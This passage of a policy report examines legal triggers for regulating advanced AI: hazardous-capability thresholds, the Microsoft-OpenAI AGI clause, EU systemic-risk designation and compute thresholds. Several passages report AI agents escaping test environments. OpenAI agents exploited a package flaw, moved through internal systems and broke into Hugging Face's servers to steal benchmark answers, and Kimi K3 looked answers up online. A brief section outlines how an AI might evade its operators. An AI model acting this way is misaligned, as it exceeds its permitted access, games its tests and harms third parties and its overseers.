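| Who might use the AI | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-funded team, for example with recent PhDs and millions of dollars |
| What the AI could do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
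| What Anthropic commits to | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security for the model, continual attempts to break the safeguards | Protections at least as strong, for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on early detection |

Both thresholds concern what people could do with the AI that they could not do without it, so neither requires a percentile. For novel weapons, the policy also sets the baseline as a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, the standard would weaken as better AI became normal, because each new model would add only a little to what people could already do with the last one.

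The two thresholds also separate models that might fall at the same general level. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it treats the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The word "treats" is useful to a drafter because it allows a company or regulator to apply the safeguards on reasonable suspicion, without first proving that the model could help someone build a weapon.

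These thresholds require a lot of judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes how much the novel-weapons assessment depended on human experts' work. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and it revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises certain protections whatever its competitors do, but offers stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry.

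#### When a high score gives little practical help

A hazardous-skill test can be as misleading as a general one if it takes place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology problems. That would be Expert performance on DeepMind's scale, at least for this one task. Zhang and colleagues also gave biology problems to novices. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

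*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this question. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the same virology test.

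Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In one task the models' output often included the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices may know too little to notice such mistakes.

The trial may have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Today's models are also much stronger than those in the trial.

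For a regulator, a laboratory trial is better evidence than a test score but takes much longer to produce. Hong's team ran its trial for eight weeks and published the results six months after it ended. The voluntary American review gives the government at most 30 days with a model. A law could use a quick test to start a review and then let the reviewers consider how much practical help the model gives.

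### Risks that no list names

A list of hazardous abilities covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. Anthropic's policy has two other thresholds, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none specifically for hacking. A general trigger can bring a system under review when it is very capable in a way nobody thought to list, and the reviewers can then look for any dangers. This is a good reason for a law to keep some general measure even if it also has specific thresholds.

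Loss of control is the other danger that plausibly depends on breadth. To stay out of its operators' control for long, a system would need several different skills, such as breaking into computers, getting money, deceiving people and repairing its own mistakes, and a serious weakness in any of them might stop it. Morris and colleagues therefore associate such catastrophes mostly with Levels 4 and 5 of their scale.

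But evading operators takes a narrower range of abilities than "most cognitive tasks". A system doesn't need to be good at conveyancing or music to do it, and may not need expert ability at all if people have given it enough access. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, in AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. A performance level doesn't measure how much people rely on a system or what it can access. Kimi K3 is a small example. Constantin reports that it drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, a month after the government institutes found it far behind at hacking.

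General ability is more relevant to automated research. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when it appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives this threshold special weight because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. In practice, the threshold is close to an Expert level for one profession, so a regulator could measure it with far fewer tasks and comparison groups than Expert AGI would require.

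### Dangers before release

Nobody can rate a model before it exists, but a developer can predict its general performance to some extent, because *Observational Scaling Laws* found that general scores rise steadily with training compute within a family of models. Later training can make this prediction wrong. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that used much more compute for later training. Within about three months, the score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. A regulator who cleared K3 in July would have needed to do another review in October.

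A review before release also comes too late for anything that happens inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and the company had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) describes what the agents did next:

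1. They found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with code packages, and used it to get out.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test.
4. They broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials, and took the answers from its live database.

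Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the idea that the agents had rebelled. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Whether an agent rebelled or followed instructions matters to researchers who study AI motives, but it would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because an agent that pursues an ordinary goal too hard can do the same damage as a hostile one.

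A trigger at Expert AGI would probably not have applied to Sol. A month earlier, DeepMind's researchers had said current models were not yet general enough even for Level 2. A threshold for hacking ability would have been much more likely to apply, since the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems. But even a well-chosen threshold would have failed if it took effect only at release. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, and a review of the customer version of Sol would have examined a model with its usual refusals in place.

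#### The exemption for research in the EU

The same gap has led to a dispute in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because of an exemption for research. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

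The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In a case like the July incident, a company could say that it had set up an isolated test and never planned to sell the prototype. The Commission could reply that the agents ended up on another company's live servers and that Sol was already a commercial product. The Commission's reply fits the facts better but strains the Act's wording, because "testing in real-world conditions" most naturally means a trial deliberately run in those conditions. If the exemption depends on the company's intention, the Act does not cover an accidental escape.

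Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Anthropic expects its sabotage threshold to matter first for systems that AI companies use heavily internally, because such a system could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. A reviewer who first saw a successor at release might then rely on evidence that the earlier system helped produce.

To cover a developer's internal uses of a new model, a law would have to require review earlier, such as when the developer first gives the model access to its internal systems. A full AGI rating would be impractical at that point, but the developer could run a short set of tests for hazardous skills and list the model's permissions before granting access.

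## Who decides that a level has been reached

A legal trigger takes effect only when someone with authority finds that a particular system has met it. In a drink-driving case, the finding rests mostly on a machine's reading. For a level such as Expert AGI, whoever makes the finding may also have to choose the tasks, the comparison group and the rule for combining scores, and those choices would largely determine the result.

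| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from a yes or a no | How others can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most: training, internal tests, known failures | Whichever answer saves it money or trouble | Only if someone else has power to overrule it |
| Contracted expert panel | What the parties agree to show it | Fees and reappointment, which both depend on the parties | As the contract provides, often by arbitration |
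| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | A yes protects it from blame for harm, and a no from blame for lost investment | A request to reconsider, then a court |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer lets it test | Future access and fees, which a harsh finding may cost it | A second test by someone else |
| Court | The evidence that the parties present | Nothing directly | Appeal to a higher court |

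A developer would benefit from a finding that its system had not reached the level that triggers a review. OpenAI once had the opposite incentive, because a finding that it had built AGI would have reduced its obligations to Microsoft.

Regulators have a reason to lean towards caution, since the public blames them for a dangerous product they let through and rarely hears about a safe one they delayed. But ministers also want investment. Jonathan Reynolds's worry that compulsory testing might lose Britain access to foreign technology would make any British official more reluctant to rule against an American model.

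An independent evaluator has a reputation to protect, so the ARC Prize Foundation's refusal to describe Astra as AGI was useful evidence. But its opinion bound nobody, because an evaluator's finding has legal force only if a statute or contract gives it that force.

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in California and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June, before any judge had decided the question. A judge would have had to rely on experts hired by the two sides to compare GPT-4 with human workers, and would probably have ruled long after newer models had replaced GPT-4.

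### The Microsoft-OpenAI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reports. It received rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI. The companies changed this exception several times:

| Version | What counted as reaching AGI | What would then have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides that it has AGI | Microsoft has no licence to the AGI system, and its other commercial terms do not cover it |
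| 2023, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same, but only from that point |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | No AGI test | Nothing |

#### The board's decision and the profit test

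The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's later case against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter and has the same gaps. OpenAI's non-profit board, which had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement, would decide when the company had met that definition.

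The clause was meant to keep a commercial partner from controlling, and perhaps misusing, a technology as powerful as AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy. The risk looked more serious once Microsoft had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models, because a board it did not control could cut off its access to future systems. Some OpenAI executives reportedly saw the clause as a way to get a better contract.

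The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft more protection. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes The Information's account that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

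That is a reasonable term for an investor, but it would have been harder to apply than the round figure makes it seem. The reported test was the *ability* to generate profits, so an auditor could not have settled it from past accounts, and the companies would have had to argue over a forecast.

The clause may have affected research on AGI levels. In June 2025 *Wired* reported that an unreleased OpenAI paper, which graded general AI in five levels, had caused concern inside the company because it might complicate a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its partnership with Microsoft. Either way, if a company publishes a careful scale, the other party to its contract can cite it in a dispute over whether AGI has been reached.

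#### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Talks with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle, according to Fortune (2025). Under the deal OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company. It also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

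A declaration of AGI would now cost Microsoft much less, but the sums were still large. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that a later cap of $38 billion would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies uncapped payments of about $135 billion, so early verification could have let OpenAI keep tens of billions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

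The choice of panel members mattered because so much money was at stake. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. It also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

The panel could not act on its own initiative either, because its task was to verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. This order works in a contract where the developer benefits from a finding that AGI has been reached, since the developer will declare it and the other party will want the claim checked. A law that makes AGI the trigger for a review has to let someone other than the developer raise the question.

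#### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the companies issued a joint statement to reassure investors and customers. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), and that arrangement lasted two more months.

A dispute about cloud computing ended it. OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might breach the Azure contract, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The amendment of 27 April lets OpenAI sell through any cloud provider and makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells. The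 Decoder puts that share at 20%.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, but only through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement never mentions AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger supports that inference. The cap, reportedly $38 billion, should make OpenAI more attractive to investors before a public offering, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*.

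OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause, so nobody knows how the panel would have performed. Even with excellent lawyers, the two companies ended up preferring a date and a dollar limit to a finding about general intelligence. They could make that change because every party to the contract took part in the negotiation. The people protected by a public safety law cannot renegotiate an equally unclear term when a difficult case arises.

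### How the European Commission designates a model

The EU's AI Act gives a similar decision to a public body, the European Commission, which decides whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

The process can start with the provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model has the high-impact capabilities the Act describes. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a set amount. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

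The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from its scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. An alert must give the facts and reasons behind the panel's suspicion. It does not bind the Commission, which decides using criteria that include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

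This procedure avoids the main weakness of the Microsoft-OpenAI panel, because the Commission can make a finding even if the developer stays silent. The Commission can also demand documents, appoint experts and evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if necessary. The public can read the criteria and the list of designated models.

A provider that objects to its designation can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but must wait six months and offer new, detailed reasons. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, usually within about two months of learning of it. On technical questions the court mostly looks for legal faults and obvious errors, so it is unlikely to reassess the model itself. Starting a case does not suspend the provider's duties.

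Those terms favour the Commission, which is acceptable when designation leads to more testing and reporting. They would be harsh if designation meant a ban, since a company might lose six months of sales before the Commission had to consider new evidence. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to act on an alert, so a model could stay in use while a well-founded warning went unanswered.

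### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another kind of decider, an American standards body that would run private tests and change them as models improve. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that advances "are outpacing our understanding of the technology" and called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

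Demis Hassabis's proposed watchdog is modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Reviewers would look for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology rather than assign an AGI level. If they found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

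#### The case for it

Few governments can match AI companies' salaries, and legislatures are slow to revise a test. An industry-funded body could hire people who understand the models, keep its questions private and replace a test as soon as models had mastered it.

The American government had no standing procedure in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company facing an improvised review cannot know in advance who will judge its model or by what test.

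Industry support makes the plan more practical because voluntary reviews can start quickly if the largest developers take part. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Altman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella among those who praised the plan. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agrees about outside testing.

#### The worry about capture

Industry support is also a reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand opposition from any one of them. If five AI companies paid equal shares of a standards body's budget, each would supply 20% of it and could leave if membership were voluntary. The five might also favour tests that they could afford and a new competitor could not.

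FINRA's independence depends on law as well as its size. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions, and a firm can then appeal to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with power to block a release might face the same objection, so it would need a government agency ready to review its decisions quickly.

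Good evidence on paid examiners comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly moved some factories to a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

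An AI standards body could copy these rules by collecting a levy, assigning evaluators itself and paying a second team to repeat some tests. It would have fewer evaluators to choose from than Gujarat had auditors, and the second team would need the same access to the model as the first. But the Gujarat experiment is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, even outside ones.

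### What a decider needs

Whoever decides that a level has been reached needs access to the model with its safeguards on and off, the developer's own test results, and the tools and permissions that customers will get. The law should guarantee this access and penalize developers that withhold it, because an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill can't safely report that it was shown too little.

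A private test should stay the same while a model is under review, though it may change between models. The decider can deposit the questions, scoring rules and human baseline with a third party before testing begins. If the developer later disputes the result, a reviewer can check that nobody altered the test after seeing the answers.

A thirty-day deadline may be long enough to test a model for a few hazardous skills, but it is far too short to recruit hundreds of skilled people in each of ten task families. A law that gives the decider a month should therefore not require a full AGI rating unless the human comparisons already exist. The law also has to specify what happens if the decider misses the deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, the developer gains by delaying its answers to the decider's questions, so the deadline should be paused until the developer replies.

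The law should provide for an appeal, heard by someone who has technical help and can see the private questions under a duty of confidence. It should say whether the developer may release the model in the meantime, and it should let someone challenge a finding that a system falls below the level. If only developers can appeal, the process will correct mistakes that hurt them but not mistakes that endanger everyone else. The EU's scientific panel could bring such challenges if the Commission had to answer its alerts.

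Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions includes an audit of who may change each one, and a law should likewise specify who may change its test. Before replacing the test, whoever assigns the levels could run the old and new versions on the same models and publish how many would change level. If six of ten models moved up, the revision would have lowered the legal threshold, and they should have to justify that publicly rather than present it as routine maintenance.

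## The triggers that enacted laws use instead

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of these laws uses an AGI level as a trigger. Legislators needed a threshold they could enforce, and mostly chose the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. The American states added the developer's revenue. Officials can check both figures without comparing the model's performance with that of skilled adults.

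### Counting operations in advance

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many of these steps that laws state the total as a power of ten. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times as large.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

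training compute = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and *U* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at half speed. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would pass the EU threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about 116.

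The other method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. This shortcut works for models that use all their parameters on every token.

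A company has to settle most of these quantities before training starts, because it must reserve the chips and choose the size of the model. The Commission therefore expects developers to make the estimate before the main training run, and a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. A performance test cannot give notice this early because the model has not yet been trained.

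The count still requires some judgment. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The guidelines also specify which work counts. If a developer privately generates 100 practice answers and trains its model on the best ten, the computing power for all 100 counts. Computing power used for safety tests and failed experiments is excluded. Developers and regulators may disagree about what to include, but an auditor with the company's records could settle most of these disputes.

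### Three state laws and a federal draft

California set the American pattern in September 2025 with SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later training by the developer, so the model in the example above would exceed the threshold if the company used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it. The strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

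New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally applied to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, and to models derived from them. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In March 2026 the state replaced these provisions with definitions close to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

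In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It uses the same compute threshold but leaves out developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

| Law or draft | Status | Independent audit | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | A published report |
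| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | A published report; large developers also need a current filing with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Every year from 2028, for large developers | As in New York |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Every six months, for large developers, by a federally licensed auditor | A published report |

Under all four texts, the developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, and must publish and follow a safety framework.

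Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the authorities, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries cover part of the period before release, which a deployment review would miss, but officials see only what the company includes in them.

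None of these texts requires official approval before release. A company can publish its report and release the model at the same time. New York and Illinois come closer to licensing, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without making a filing. The New York filing is closer to a business registration than an inspection, since the company identifies itself, its owners and its contacts, and pays a fee.

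*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an outside auditor to check the company's compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. Those are sensible precautions, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The auditor also checks only whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

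Fines for violating the state laws are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation. Illinois and New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal draft would give auditors a larger role. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Jay Obernolte's office adds that they could refer violations to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. A court might therefore stop a company that broke the rules, but a company that followed them would not need anyone's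 permission. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably suspend much of what the three states have enacted.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency gives outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack, but the company still decides whether to release a model, so a legislature that wants deployment review would have to require it separately.

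#### Where human expertise appears in the state laws

All three state laws use the word "expert" in defining catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

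Much less depends on this phrase than on "human expert level" in the Sanders-Casar bill or the Future of Life Institute's tiers. It describes a danger that a company must assess once it is covered, and coverage is based on compute and revenue. The phrase also concerns only one kind of task, so nobody has to decide what "most cognitive tasks" means.

The laws leave the harder measurement to large developers, each of which must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The statutes do not set those thresholds, so two companies can comply while applying quite different standards to similar models. The public can compare the standards, and the authorities can punish a company for ignoring its own, but the laws provide no common scale for either to use.

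### The European Union's comparison with other models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making performance a legal trigger. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it compares a model with other models rather than with people.

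An earlier step in the Act resembles the generality column of DeepMind's matrix. A model counts as general-purpose only if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission concluded that it was "not feasible" to list the capabilities and tasks that would establish this, a problem Morris and colleagues had left to a future benchmark. The Commission instead uses a rough test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

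Officials can depart from that test when it misclassifies a model. A chess program or a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations.

#### The presumption and how to rebut it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also provides for assessment by benchmarks and other technical tools, and it lets the Commission revise the compute figure. Without further rules on benchmarks, developers must notify the Commission mainly when a model crosses the compute threshold.

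A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and the Commission advises adding details of the model's design, training data and expected tools. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

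A company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model by an inefficient method would have a good case for exemption if the model scored far below the current leaders on a broad set of tests. A company with a leading model that refuses every dangerous request would not, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. It treats them as part of the developer's duties once the model is in the class. The developer must comply with these duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission can later reverse an exemption if the facts change.

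The American state definitions have no such procedure, so a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations remains covered even if the model turns out to be mediocre.

The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute;
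- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end-users.

That list includes much of what the scales earlier in this report measure, such as generality, learning and autonomy. But the Act gives no numbers for most of the criteria and no formula for combining them. The Commission weighs them together, which would be a poor basis for a prison sentence but is acceptable for a duty to test and report.

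#### A standard that moves with the leaders

The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and it expects the standard to change over time. Legislators therefore do not have to predict which score will matter in three years. Testers also do not have to recruit human panels, since they can run two models on the same tasks in an afternoon.

A standard that rises with the leading models has a serious drawback when the danger stays the same. If a model released in 2026 could help a novice make a biological weapon, so could an equally capable model released in 2029, but by then its developer might show that it was well behind the leading models and ask for an exemption. Anthropic avoided this problem in its own policy on novel weapons by fixing the baseline at the models of 2023. Under the AI Act, the Commission could argue that the 2029 model's reach makes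 its impact equivalent, but the Act's wording fits widely used models better than dangerous ones with few users.

Because the comparison is relative, the best model in the world would also qualify even if it were harmless and worse than the median adult at most tasks. The Act does not say how many models count as "the most advanced", so a developer ranked eighth could argue that the phrase means the top three, much as a developer near the Expert level could argue over the meaning of "most".

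#### Attempts to change the figure

The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and governments have been asking the Commission to revise it since before it took effect. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

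LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports from an internal note that, in February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not further criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although it expected to begin enforcement in August and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ at the end of August.

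In 2026, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as planned.

### Why compute is losing its accuracy

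The Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached that figure. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites these figures as evidence that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon cover far too many.

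If the projection is right, developers will add more than one model a week on average between 2027 and 2030. An office could cope with receiving reports at that rate, but if it had to examine each model for a month before release, it would have four or five examinations under way at any time, each needing its own team.

Better training methods cause the opposite error, letting dangerous models fall below the threshold. If a dangerous capability took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach it after one year with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American threshold. After three years it would take about 7 × 10²⁴, below the European one.

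The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, but the decline in the compute needed for any given ability is a reason to lower it. Updating the figure every year cannot address both.

#### Distillation

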